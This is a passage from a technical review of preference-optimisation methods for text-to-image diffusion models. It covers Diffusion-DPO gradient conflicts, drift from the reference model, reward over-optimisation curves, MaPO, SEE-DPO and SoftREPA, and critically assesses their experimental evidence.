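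The increase from 0.17 to 0.62 probably overstates the safeguard's effect. Fu and colleagues evaluated released checkpoints wherever they existed, and the 0.17 appears to come from the public Diffusion-DPO model, which may differ from their own run in more than the safeguard. The DMPO comparison is better matched because they implemented that baseline themselves. The gains on SDXL were small. With the safeguard, the Diffusion-DPO model scored higher on ImageReward for only 52 per cent of prompts.

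The longer runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 provide a whole training curve, which a released checkpoint cannot. With the safeguard, HPSv2 and PickScore scores kept rising and settled at a higher level, whereas under plain Diffusion-DPO they levelled off or declined early. The gap between the two runs widened with further training. Sample images from the run with the safeguard also kept their structure and style.

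Much of the benefit comes from weakening the rejected term, even by a constant amount. When Fu and colleagues held $\lambda$ constant, they obtained about 70 per cent of the full method's gain in HPSv2 and 60 per cent in PickScore. For Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, they set $\mu$ to 0.9, which reduces the computed limit to a tenth of its value. The method is then closer to ordinary training on the preferred images alone, which scored 0.66 on ImageReward, slightly above the safeguarded model.

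The effect of the slack is even clearer on FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters. With $\mu$ set to 0.99, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ was typically about 0.1, so the ratio before the slack must have been about 10. Because the program caps the factor at 1, the rejected gradient would have stayed at full strength without the slack. The protection therefore came from the slack, which has to be chosen by experiment. The authors argue that the slack makes up for alignment between the weight gradients that the output gradients do not capture. In support, they show that on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on Ovis-U1, another image generator, the approximate and exact versions produced closely matching values of $\lambda$ once each had a suitable $\mu$.

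The most severe failure also occurred on FLUX.1-dev. Diffusion-DPO at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ reduced the model's ImageReward score from 0.99 to −0.78 and its score on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions, from 0.66 to 0.23. At a hundredth of that learning rate, the model barely changed. With the safeguard and the original learning rate, ImageReward rose to 1.11 and GenEval to 0.71. Fu and colleagues conclude that plain Diffusion-DPO tends either to destabilise large models of this kind or to leave them unchanged. But they tested only two learning rates, so an intermediate rate might have worked.

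The guarantee has limits, some of which the paper states. It holds for very small steps, but a step of ordinary size can still raise the preferred error where the error surface curves sharply. The output gradients may also give a noisy or biased estimate of how closely the weight gradients agree. The derivation considers one pair at a time, whereas the training program averages over a batch of 2,048 pairs, and an update for one pair can raise the error on another.

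Fu and colleagues suggest increasing $\mu$ if the preferred error drifts upwards early in training and reducing it if the margin stops growing. This requires logging the preferred error separately, which would reveal the problem even in a run without the safeguard.

### A test on points in a plane

With real images, poor training pairs or inconsistent judges could also explain a decline. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) removed these possibilities with a toy problem in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*. Their data were eight separate clusters of points in a plane. They labelled alternate clusters as preferred and rejected, trained a small diffusion model on all eight, and then applied Diffusion-DPO to randomly drawn pairs. Ideally, the generated points would then spread over the four preferred clusters.

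As preference training continued, the points the model generated became unevenly distributed and collapsed to varying degrees at all three values of $\beta$ tested (0.5, 1 and 3). Ordinary training on the preferred points alone was stable and reproduced their clusters well. The labels were perfectly consistent and the model could represent the preferred clusters, so the failure must come from the preference training itself.

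To find the cause of the collapse, the paper splits the objective into a positive part, based on the average log-likelihood of preferred points, and a negative part, based on that of rejected points. At large $\beta$, the curves for both parts fell. The paper interprets this as a fall in the probability of both kinds of point and hypothesises that this unchecked fall is a key reason for the collapse. But its formulas define the two parts as *negative* log-likelihoods, which fall when the probabilities rise. The interpretation is correct only if the plot shows log-likelihoods without the minus sign, as the accompanying text suggests.

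Even then, the average log-likelihood of preferred points can fall without the model generating fewer of them. Suppose each of the eight clusters starts with an eighth of the probability, and training puts 97 per cent of the total in one preferred cluster, 1 per cent in each of the other three and almost none in the rejected clusters. The preferred clusters' combined share doubles from 50 to nearly 100 per cent. Yet the average logarithm of their individual shares falls from −2.08 to −3.46, because the three 1 per cent shares have much lower logarithms than before. The curves could therefore reflect a loss of variety among preferred points as well as a general loss of probability.

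The proposed remedy adapts classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for generating images. At each denoising step, the software compares predictions made with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, which makes the image follow the prompt more closely. Jiang and colleagues apply the same idea to preferences. In preference-guided diffusion (PGD), the software combines the reference model's prediction with that of a model trained by Diffusion-DPO:

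$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + \gamma\,(\epsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

The user sets the strength $\gamma$ when generating images, so a model trained with only small updates can still have a strong effect. In the toy problem, a strength of 3 moved many points to the preferred clusters without severe collapse, but very high strengths reproduced the original failure.

A second version, contrastive PGD, avoids the push during training altogether. It trains one network on preferred images and another on rejected images, both with the ordinary denoising loss, and subtracts their predictions only during generation:

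$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + \gamma\,(\epsilon_{+} - \epsilon_{-})$$

Each network only ever lowers its own error, so neither has a term that grows without limit.

Jiang and colleagues measured how often each method's image scored higher than the original model's, averaging over six scoring networks and two sets of prompts. On SDXL, this happened 65.2 per cent of the time for Diffusion-DPO, 70.3 for PGD and 70.8 for contrastive PGD. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the figures were 63.8, 63.7 and 68.8, so only the contrastive version improved on Diffusion-DPO. For each of 55 prompts, 20 people also saw images from six systems and could choose up to three. They chose PGD's image 45.5 per cent of the time, compared with 33.0 for contrastive PGD, 29.5 for Diffusion-DPO and 18.9 for the original model.

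These results show that the method works on real images, but they are weaker evidence about what causes the damage. The Diffusion-DPO baselines were released checkpoints, trained at an effective learning rate about 20 times the authors' own. Contrastive PGD also seems to need more than separate training. In one ablation, its win rates stayed near 50 per cent when the authors weighted all training examples equally, and reached 58 to 76 per cent when they weighted them by a factor taken from the DPO loss.

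Guidance also has drawbacks. PGD doubles the time needed to generate an image and contrastive PGD triples it, although a single network could be trained to imitate the combined prediction. On SDXL, scores improved up to a guidance strength of about 6 and then fell, though they fell less for models trained for fewer steps. Guidance that is too strong still damages the images, but the user can reduce it without retraining.

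### Pairs that share most of their content

The overlap between gradients should be greatest when the two images are nearly the same. Wu, Kag and colleagues made similar pairs of videos to remove a bias towards slow movement. Annotators tended to prefer slow-moving clips because these contained fewer visible errors, and DPO then taught the model to produce less movement. The researchers partly covered a real video with noise and had the model restore it twice, which produced two clips with the same layout and movement that differed mainly in detail.

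Training on these matched pairs preserved movement but produced videos with worse visual quality and text alignment than DPO on independently generated pairs. On VisionReward, a network that predicts human judgements of video, the model scored 0.341 instead of 0.371 for visual quality and 0.843 instead of 0.867 for text alignment. Its movement score was 0.652 instead of 0.535.

Part of the explanation may be that matched pairs offer less variety. Wu, Kag and colleagues also identify a problem in the gradient. When a region looks the same in both videos and has received the same noise, the correct prediction there is also the same. If the network predicted that region equally well in both, the pull towards the preferred video and the push away from the rejected one would roughly cancel. But the network uses the whole frame to predict each part, so a distorted hand in the rejected video can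 worsen its predictions for an undistorted wall nearby. The larger error on the wall produces a larger gradient, so the push outweighs the pull, and training makes the model worse at denoising the undistorted wall.

They checked the first half of this argument on still images with FLUX.1-dev. They encoded 5,195 real photographs in the model's compressed format and blurred a central patch covering 6.25 per cent of the area, at four strengths. They then compared the model's errors on the intact and blurred versions under the same noise. Outside the patch, where the two versions were identical, the error was higher for the blurred version, and the difference increased with the strength of the blur. This confirms the imbalance that the argument requires, but the experiment involved no preference training, so it does not show a model unlearning good content. Artificial blur may also affect predictions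 differently from the mistakes that generators make.

In principle, the remedy is to treat the shared regions as ties and leave them out of the loss. DenseDPO does this only for whole seconds of video. Annotators compare the two videos second by second, and the loss excludes seconds without a clear winner. With 10,000 matched pairs labelled this way, visual quality rose to 0.376 and text alignment to 0.863, and the movement score returned to the original model's 0.680. The gain disappeared when the researchers combined each pair's labels into a single majority vote, so better annotation did not cause it. The improvement supports the shared-region argument only indirectly, because a second with a clear winner still contains plenty of shared background, and the detailed labels carry more information than one vote per video.

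The two images in a Pick-a-Pic pair are generated separately and usually differ in layout, so far fewer of their regions match. The argument matters more when one image is an edited or partly regenerated copy of the other.

### Likelihood displacement in language models

Researchers had already seen a similar effect in language models, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al., 2025) calls likelihood displacement. During DPO training, the preferred response becomes less likely even as its probability relative to the rejected response grows. Suppose a model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.30, the rejected one 0.20 and all others 0.50. If training changes these to 0.20, 0.01 and 0.79, the preferred response goes from 1.5 to 20 times as likely as the rejected one, so the DPO loss falls. But the model now produces the preferred response less often, and all the probability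 lost by the two responses has gone to responses that no annotator compared.

The gradient argument applies directly to language models. With log-probabilities in place of denoising errors, the same derivation shows that the preferred response becomes less likely when the two responses' gradients are similar enough and the rejected response's gradient is longer. Wu, Kag and colleagues cite the work on DPO-Positive, a modified loss for language models, which found that DPO can make preferred responses less likely when the two responses share most of their text, differing by only a few edits. Meng and colleagues connect the joint movement of their two loss terms with what language-model researchers call gradient entanglement.

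The analogy with language models is weaker in one respect. A language model's probabilities add up to one, so when the preferred response loses probability, other responses must gain it. Denoising errors have no fixed total, so a diffusion model can become worse at denoising the preferred image, the rejected image and every other image at the same time.

The push can also grow larger in diffusion models than in language models. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score and converts the scores into probabilities. However unlikely a rejected token becomes, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to each score stays between −1 and 1. The gradient of the squared error used to train diffusion models has no such limit. This may help explain why Wu, Kag and colleagues found preference training of diffusion models much less stable than DPO for language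 models. When they trained all the weights of their video model, they saw unstable training and reward hacking, so they trained a small set of added weights and stopped early.

In both fields, a worse fit to the preferred example matters only if the model's own output gets worse. A preferred image is only the better of two, and a strong model may already produce better images than either. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training on the preferred images of Pick-a-Pic lowered SDXL's ImageReward score from 0.90 to 0.85. Keeping the error on preferred images from rising is therefore most useful when those images are better than what the model can already produce, as they generally were for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

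## Distance from the starting model

Drift away from the reference model is a second possible cause of the rise and fall in image scores. The loss is computed only on the stored preference pairs, which cover a tiny part of what a text-to-image model can produce. The model's own images could therefore get worse even if training never raised the error on a preferred image.

### What the training pairs leave open

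Suppose a model can make only three images for a prompt, A, B and C, and the reference model makes each of them a third of the time. In the dataset's only two comparisons, one person preferred A to B and another preferred B to A, so C was never compared with either.

| Model | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | DPO loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.693 | 0 |
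| Never makes C | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.693 | 0.41 |
| Makes almost nothing but C | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.693 | 0.99 |

All three models reach the lowest possible loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. The contradictory votes put the minimum at a finite ratio, but the loss wouldn't constrain C's probability if the votes were unanimous either. The example is adapted from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), which uses it to explain how a preference loss can move probability to outputs that no one compared. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also trained a small network on a single preference between two paths through a branching tree. With DPO and two related losses, the network gave substantial probability to paths outside the comparison, while the two compared paths became less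 likely.

Moving probability to pictures that no one compared can be useful. The network uses the same weights for every image, so what it learns from the stored pairs carries over to new prompts, which is the purpose of the training. But the loss does not measure whether the pictures no one compared get better or worse.

### Why beta does not cap the drift

The objective behind DPO does contain such a check. Written as a single average, it is

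$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\,r(c,x) - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}\right].$$

The average is over images that the trained model generates. In the last row of the table, the penalty would be about $1.08\beta$ each time the model generated C. The preference loss uses the same $\beta$ and log-ratio, but evaluates them only on stored images. Training with this loss doesn't involve generating C, so the penalty is never applied.

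Training can also push the log-ratios of the two stored images in a pair too far apart. In the ideal solution, the log-ratio gap equals the gap in reward divided by $\beta$. If 70 per cent of people prefer one image, the reward gap is 0.85, so the log-ratio gap should be 8.5 at a $\beta$ of 0.1 and 0.85 at a $\beta$ of 1. But when each pair has only one recorded vote, the best-fitting gap is infinite for any $\beta$.

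A larger $\beta$ lets the model reach a given loss while moving less from the starting model, but it sets no maximum distance. The drift also depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

### The curve of quality against drift

The standard picture of quality rising and then falling as a model drifts from its starting point comes from language models. Measuring true quality at many distances would have required too many human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They kept 10 per cent of these for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy.

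They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the program generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both, the gold score first rose and later fell as the model was pushed further towards high proxy scores. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

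$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. With a larger $b$, quality starts to fall at a smaller distance. In the reinforcement-learning formula, quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ were 1 and $b$ were 0.4, quality would peak at a KL divergence of about 20 and return to its starting level at about 148. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

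The curve alone shows only a correlation, because drift increases with the amount of optimisation. But Gao and colleagues also changed the drift directly by adding KL penalties of different strengths to reinforcement learning. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the model stop sooner on the same curve, so its effect resembled early stopping. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

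"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that over-optimisation does not begin at one fixed distance from the starting model. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to improve the model and to over-optimise it. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting quality, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially and add little divergence.

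More preference data gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

The budget limits the gain when $K$ is small, but the amount of data becomes the limit as $K$ grows. The useful budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the useful budget and raises the achievable gain by about 41 per cent.

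Aouad and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form for a simplified problem, where the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution. To test the part of the formula that concerns data, they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold score with noiseless labels, and about 95 to 96 per cent with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, however, $\log M$ alone fitted almost equally well. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a new one. Their formula explains why more data permits more drift, but it cannot show how much drift to allow for an image model trained on Pick-a-Pic.

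### The same curve without a separate reward model

In those experiments the model could exploit a proxy's errors. DPO has no separate proxy, so it was unclear whether the same curve would appear. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with IPO, whose squared loss has a finite target for the margin, and SLiC, whose loss reaches zero once the margin passes a fixed value. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each loss and measured how often GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

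Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with the weakest constraint on divergence often reached their highest win rate only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model diverged most from its starting model, and its win rate fell almost at once. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

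Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate without establishing the curve's exact shape. The training loss had little relation to the win rate. Among models of the same size, accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses also had little relation to it.

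The experiments also complicate the previous section's account of damage to preferred examples, because they show that some loss of fit to those examples can accompany real improvement. The average log-probability of preferred responses fell during training, but the win rate rose at first and declined only after a certain point. In this set-up, the starting model had already been trained on the preferred responses, so almost any movement away from it made them less likely.

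The researchers set $\beta$ and the number of steps, and the amount of drift depended on both. Smaller values of $\beta$ led to more drift by the end of training. But Kruzhilov's experiments showed that $\beta$ also changes the size of each update, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of update size. The evidence is strongest for the narrower claim that a model can over-optimise without a separate reward model to exploit, and within a single pass through its data.

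### Moving the reference model in image training

*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* reports the most direct experiment on image models. It starts from the premise that ordinary Diffusion-DPO keeps the trained model too close to the original. To let the model move further away, the researchers replaced the reference model with the current trained model every 16, 32 or 64 steps. Immediately after each replacement, the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the updates return to full strength.

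Without a limit, the reference model drifted steadily away from the original, the margin and the denoising errors both grew, and replacing the reference model frequently caused PickScore to drop sharply. An earlier version of the paper suggests that a reference model that can no longer make plausible images also can't constrain the trained model.

The researchers then limited the reference model's divergence from the original. Once it exceeded 0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 or 0.002 for SDXL, the program stopped replacing the reference model. They decided against a second KL penalty on the trained model itself because they expected it to restrict learning. The next table gives average scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on test prompts from Pick-a-Pic.

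| Training method | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.36 | 27.19 | 0.32 |
| $\beta$ cut from 5,000 to 1,000 | 21.26 | 27.16 | 0.23 |
| Learning rate five times as high | 19.75 | 24.95 | −0.39 |
| Reference reset to the original at the threshold | 21.50 | 27.16 | 0.38 |
| Reference frozen at the threshold (full method) | 21.93 | 27.84 | 0.65 |

The full method also gives more weight to the early, noisiest denoising steps, but most of the gain came from the limited replacement, which reached 21.88 on PickScore and 0.58 on ImageReward by itself. Lowering $\beta$ and raising the learning rate also let the model move further from the starting model, but neither helped, so how a model moves evidently matters as well as how far.

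The training used human choices, and all these scores served only as checks. The gain was smaller on SDXL. The full method's image scored higher on ImageReward than Diffusion-DPO's for 54 per cent of prompts there, compared with 66 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gain was also small for other losses. In the earlier version, the average win rate against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 69.4 to 78.8 per cent for Diffusion-DPO, but only from 76.9 to 77.5 per cent for DSPO. Ordinary training on the preferred images alone reached 76.8 per cent.

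This experiment varied drift directly, so it is stronger evidence than a curve from a single run. More drift helped up to a limit, and unlimited drift did harm. However, the main comparison is between limited and unlimited replacement. The paper's drawing of preference score peaking at medium divergence is an illustration, not a plot of measurements.

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two diffusion models exactly, so the researchers approximated it by the difference between the two models' denoising errors on a small sample of preferred images. A rise in this estimate therefore usually means that the error on preferred images has risen, which is the damage that conflicting gradients cause. Because the researchers limited drift and this error together, their result cannot show which matters more. The estimate also does not directly measure changes in the new images the model generates,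 which are the images a true KL divergence would be computed on.

### Changing what the model stays close to

*SEE-DPO* finds that a KL penalty reduces reward hacking in diffusion models but doesn't eliminate it, and attributes part of the problem to the reference model. The paper argues that the reference model already produces too little variety for each prompt, so a model held close to it starts from a narrow range of images, and preference training narrows that range further.

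Their remedy adds a term for entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many outputs. The algebra shows that this is equivalent to measuring the KL divergence from a flattened reference distribution:

$$p_{\text{flat}}(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)^{1/(1+\gamma)}$$

If the reference model makes two images 90 and 10 per cent of the time, setting $\gamma$ to 3 changes the target frequencies to 63 and 37 per cent. The method therefore encourages movement away from the original model, but towards more variety. In the Diffusion-DPO loss, the change amounts to dividing the reference model's denoising errors by $1+\gamma$.

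The researchers tested the entropy term during prolonged training with three methods. D3PO and SPO train on the model's own images, ranked by PickScore or a version of it. Without the term, both methods' scores fell steeply early on. D3PO's scores then rose while its images became repetitive and distorted, and SPO's scores stayed low. Diffusion-DPO, which learned from previously collected human choices, showed neither pattern. The researchers think its much larger dataset of over 800,000 images protected it from early overfitting.

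With the entropy term, ImageReward rose from 0.14 to 0.33 for Diffusion-DPO, from 0.19 to 0.59 for SPO and from −0.21 to 0.00 for D3PO. ImageReward was not a training target, so these gains are fair evidence of better images. The entropy term may not account for all of the improvement, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ together with $\gamma$ for their own models and left the baselines at default settings.

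Of the three methods, only D3PO fits the loss-of-variety explanation well. In the paper, the average pixel difference between images made for the same prompt fell from 0.375 for the original model to 0.246 after D3PO. It barely changed after Diffusion-DPO (0.374) and rose after SPO (0.445). However, pixel difference is a crude measure of variety because distortion can also raise it, and the ten participants in the user study did see more variety with the entropy term, even for SPO.

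The paper also varied $\beta$, which controls how strongly training pulls the model towards the initial distribution. With SPO and a $\gamma$ of 3, PickScore was high at small values of $\beta$ and fell steeply as $\beta$ increased. The paper suggests that a strong pull limits exploration and slows learning. PickScore is closely related to SPO's training target, so a high value at small $\beta$ could partly reflect exploitation of the scorer.

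### When staying close prevents learning

A tight anchor is a more serious problem when the reference model rarely makes the kind of image people want. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, call this reference mismatch. Suppose users want cartoons, and for some prompt the reference model gives a particular cartoon a probability of 0.001 and a realistic alternative 0.1. Training changes these to 0.005 and 0.05. The ratio of the cartoon's probability to the alternative's has risen tenfold, and with $\beta$ at 1 the DPO loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.095, but the model is still ten times as likely to make the realistic image.

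With unlimited training, the model would eventually favour the cartoon, because the loss has no finite minimum. The argument therefore applies to what a model learns from a limited number of pairs and steps, while the updates are still large.

Hong and colleagues tested whether Diffusion-DPO could teach SDXL a cartoon style. They made 1,000 pairs in which SDXL had drawn the preferred image as a cartoon and the rejected one realistically. Diffusion-DPO failed to teach the style. They tried values of $\beta$ from 50 to 2,500, and the lower values did not solve the problem. Their own method, MaPO, which has no reference model, did produce cartoons.

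Hong, Paul and colleagues extended the comparison to five tasks in the 2026 version of *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*. They estimated mismatch by comparing the model's images with the training images using DINOv2, a network that represents an image's visual content. Mismatch was smallest for general preference training and largest for teaching a model to draw one specific object or animal. When they compared MaPO with Diffusion-DPO under similar conditions on three tasks (cultural representation, safe generation and cartoon style), MaPO's advantage grew with the mismatch.

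Hong and colleagues describe this as a positive correlation, and three tasks cannot establish more than that. The tasks differ in subject as well as in mismatch. Besides removing the reference model used in Diffusion-DPO, MaPO adds ordinary training on the preferred images and uses a bounded score for each image. A direct test would vary only the reference model, with the same loss and data.

The same distance from the starting model can reflect a new skill or a loss of old ones, so interpreting a drift measurement requires looking at the generated images too. A model that cannot draw cartoons, for example, has to move a long way to learn, and a threshold chosen for small improvements in general image quality could prevent this.

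## Contrastive training on matching and mismatched captions

Preference pairs are expensive to collect, and the two images in a pair usually differ in much more than how well they follow the prompt. Some methods avoid both problems by comparing a matching and a mismatched caption for the same image. They need only captioned images, because a program can take the mismatched caption from another image or make one by editing the correct caption. The loss falls as the denoising error with the matching caption decreases relative to the error with the mismatched one. It can therefore also fall because the model has become worse with the mismatched caption, just as Diffusion-DPO's loss can fall because the model has become worse on rejected images.

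### How SoftREPA compares captions

SoftREPA, the method proposed in *Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think*, trains on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Each training step takes a small batch of photographs with their captions and adds the same noise, at the same level, to every photograph. The network then denoises each photograph once with its own caption and once with each of the other captions in the batch. These other captions serve as the mismatched captions, so nobody has to write or label them separately.

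The loss treats the result as a multiple-choice question. If $u_j$ is the similarity between the image and caption $j$, and there are $N$ captions including the image's own, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(u_{\text{own}})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_j)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption. This loss is called InfoNCE, and CLIP learned to match images with texts by minimising a version of it. A model that cannot tell the captions apart gives each one a probability of $1/N$ and has a loss of $\log N$, or 2.77 with 16 captions.

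SoftREPA uses the denoising error to measure how well a caption matches an image, whereas CLIP compares their representations. The reasoning is that a caption that describes the image should help the network identify the noise in its input.

SoftREPA trains extra vectors called soft tokens, which contain fewer than a million parameters in total. It adds four soft tokens at each of the first five layers of Stable Diffusion 3. The network discards each set after its layer and inserts a new one at the next. The tokens vary with the layer and the noise level, but they are the same for every prompt, in both training and image generation.

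### The link to mutual information

The pointwise mutual information between an image $x$ and a caption $y$ is $\log\,[p(x\mid y)/p(x)]$, which measures how much more likely the caption makes the image. For an ideal denoiser, $\log p(x\mid y)$ equals a constant minus a weighted total of the denoising errors over all noise levels. The average of $p(x\mid y_j)$ over the captions in the batch can stand in for $p(x)$. With these two substitutions, the average over all the images, which is the mutual information between images and captions, becomes

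$$I(X;Y) \approx \log N - \mathcal{L}.$$

The estimate is zero when the loss is at chance level and rises as the loss falls. However, real networks are not ideal denoisers, and *CANDOR* warns that a difference between denoising errors is not guaranteed to approximate this quantity.

High mutual information also doesn't guarantee good images. Suppose there are two captions, and the model gives an image a probability of 0.02 with its own caption and 0.01 with the other. The pointwise mutual information is 0.29. If training lowers these probabilities to 0.01 and 0.001, the pointwise mutual information rises to 0.60, although the model is now half as likely to produce the image from the right caption.

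### Limiting the similarity

The derivation uses the negative of the error as the similarity, $u_j = -e_j/\tau$, where $e_j$ is the denoising error with caption $j$ and the temperature $\tau$ sets the scale. A squared error has no upper limit, so this similarity has no lower limit, and the model can bring the loss ever closer to zero by making the errors on mismatched captions larger. The SoftREPA researchers found that this version could make training unstable, although they show no comparison of the two versions. They therefore put the error inside an exponential:

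$$u_j = \exp\!\big(-e_j/\tau(t)\big)$$

The similarity is now 1 for a perfect prediction and approaches 0 as the error grows. The loss is lowest when the matching caption has a similarity of 1 and all the others have 0, so it can never fall below

$$\mathcal{L}_{\min} = -\log\frac{e}{e + N - 1} = \log\!\Big(1 + \frac{N-1}{e}\Big),$$

where $e$ without a subscript is the constant 2.718. With 16 captions the floor is 1.87. Even a model that separates the captions perfectly gives the right one a probability of only 15 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for guessing. The floor is this high because the softmax, the outer fraction in the loss, has a temperature of 1. Dividing the similarities by 0.1 first would lower it to less than 0.001.

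The published settings for SDXL list one matching and 15 mismatched pairs per batch, which fits this calculation. The settings for Stable Diffusion 3 list four matching and 12 mismatched pairs. If that means four images with four captions each, the loss has a floor of 0.74 and a chance level of 1.39. In either case, a loss that levels off well above zero does not mean that training has failed.

The exponential also changes how hard training pushes. Gradient descent raises the error on mismatched caption $j$ with a strength of

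$$\frac{p_j}{\tau}\exp(-e_j/\tau),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the softmax gives to that caption. With the raw error as the similarity, the strength is just $p_j/\tau$. The table compares the two versions for one matching and 15 mismatched captions, with errors in units of $\tau$. The push is relative to its strength in the first row.

| Matching error | Mismatched errors | Loss, raw error | Push, raw error | Loss, exponential | Push, exponential |
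|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.77 | 100% | 2.77 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.31 | 96% | 2.55 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.47 | 82% | 2.34 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.15 | 15% | 2.22 | 1% |
| 5.0 | 5.5 | 2.31 | 96% | 2.77 | 0.7% |

With the exponential, the push has almost disappeared by the time the mismatched errors reach 5. In the last row, the model has become much worse with every caption. The raw version's loss is the same as in the second row, because it depends only on differences between errors, like the margin in Diffusion-DPO. The exponential version's loss is back at chance level, so the failure would be visible. But the pull towards a lower error on the matching caption has shrunk to about 1 per cent of its initial strength, so the loss would do little to repair the model.

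Under ordinary conditions, the pull on the matching caption lasts longer in SoftREPA than in Diffusion-DPO, where it weakens as the margin grows. In SoftREPA, its strength is $(1-p_{\text{own}})\exp(-e_{\text{own}}/\tau)/\tau$. With 16 captions, $1-p_{\text{own}}$ falls only from 0.94 at chance level to 0.85 at the floor, so learning to tell the captions apart barely reduces the pull.

Bounding the similarity does not limit the error, and a larger error on a mismatched caption always lowers the loss, though by less and less. The exponential also weakens the link to mutual information, because the similarity is no longer a log-likelihood. The researchers found that the version matching the derivation was unstable.

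### Better prompt-following at a cost

SoftREPA's results on Stable Diffusion 3 are mixed. ImageReward, multiplied by 100, rose from 94.3 to 108.5 on COCO captions, and HPS rose from 28.1 to 28.9, while PickScore barely changed. None of these scores was a training target. But the Fréchet inception distance (FID) worsened from 31.6 to 36.2. FID uses an image-recognition network to compare the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower values are better. It can rise because images look less realistic or because they become less varied. SoftREPA had trained on COCO photographs, so a shift towards another kind of picture is unlikely to explain the rise.

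GenEval tests whether images have the requested objects, colours and positions. The model improved in some of these areas and got worse in others. The table gives the share of images that met each kind of request.

| Model | Two objects | Counting | Position | Colour of each object | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Soft tokens in layers 1–5 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
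| Soft tokens in layers 1–2 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Layers 1–5 with a counting loss | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The overall score rose slightly while counting accuracy almost halved. The researchers think the soft tokens make the model overemphasise the text, so it draws too many copies of an object the prompt mentions. The contrastive loss would do little to discourage this, because if the other captions in the batch describe a kitchen and a ski slope, a model can identify the caption "three dogs" without counting the dogs.

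Both remedies in the table lost most of the gains. Using soft tokens in only two layers improved counting but removed nearly all of the model's advantage in giving each object the right colour. Adding a loss based on an object detector's count raised the counting score to 0.59 but left the other scores close to the original model's.

The original model's weights stayed frozen throughout, so freezing them does not prevent this kind of damage. The damage also depends on the number of added vectors. With soft tokens in five layers, ImageReward was between 1.05 and 1.06 for one, four or eight tokens per layer, but fell to 0.80 with 16 and 0.68 with 32, which the researchers suspect was due to overfitting to the training data. With eight tokens per layer, going from four layers to seven lowered ImageReward from 1.01 to 0.94 while the CLIP score rose slightly, from 0.266 to 0.269. Choosing between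 these two models on text matching alone would have meant picking the one with the lower predicted human preference.

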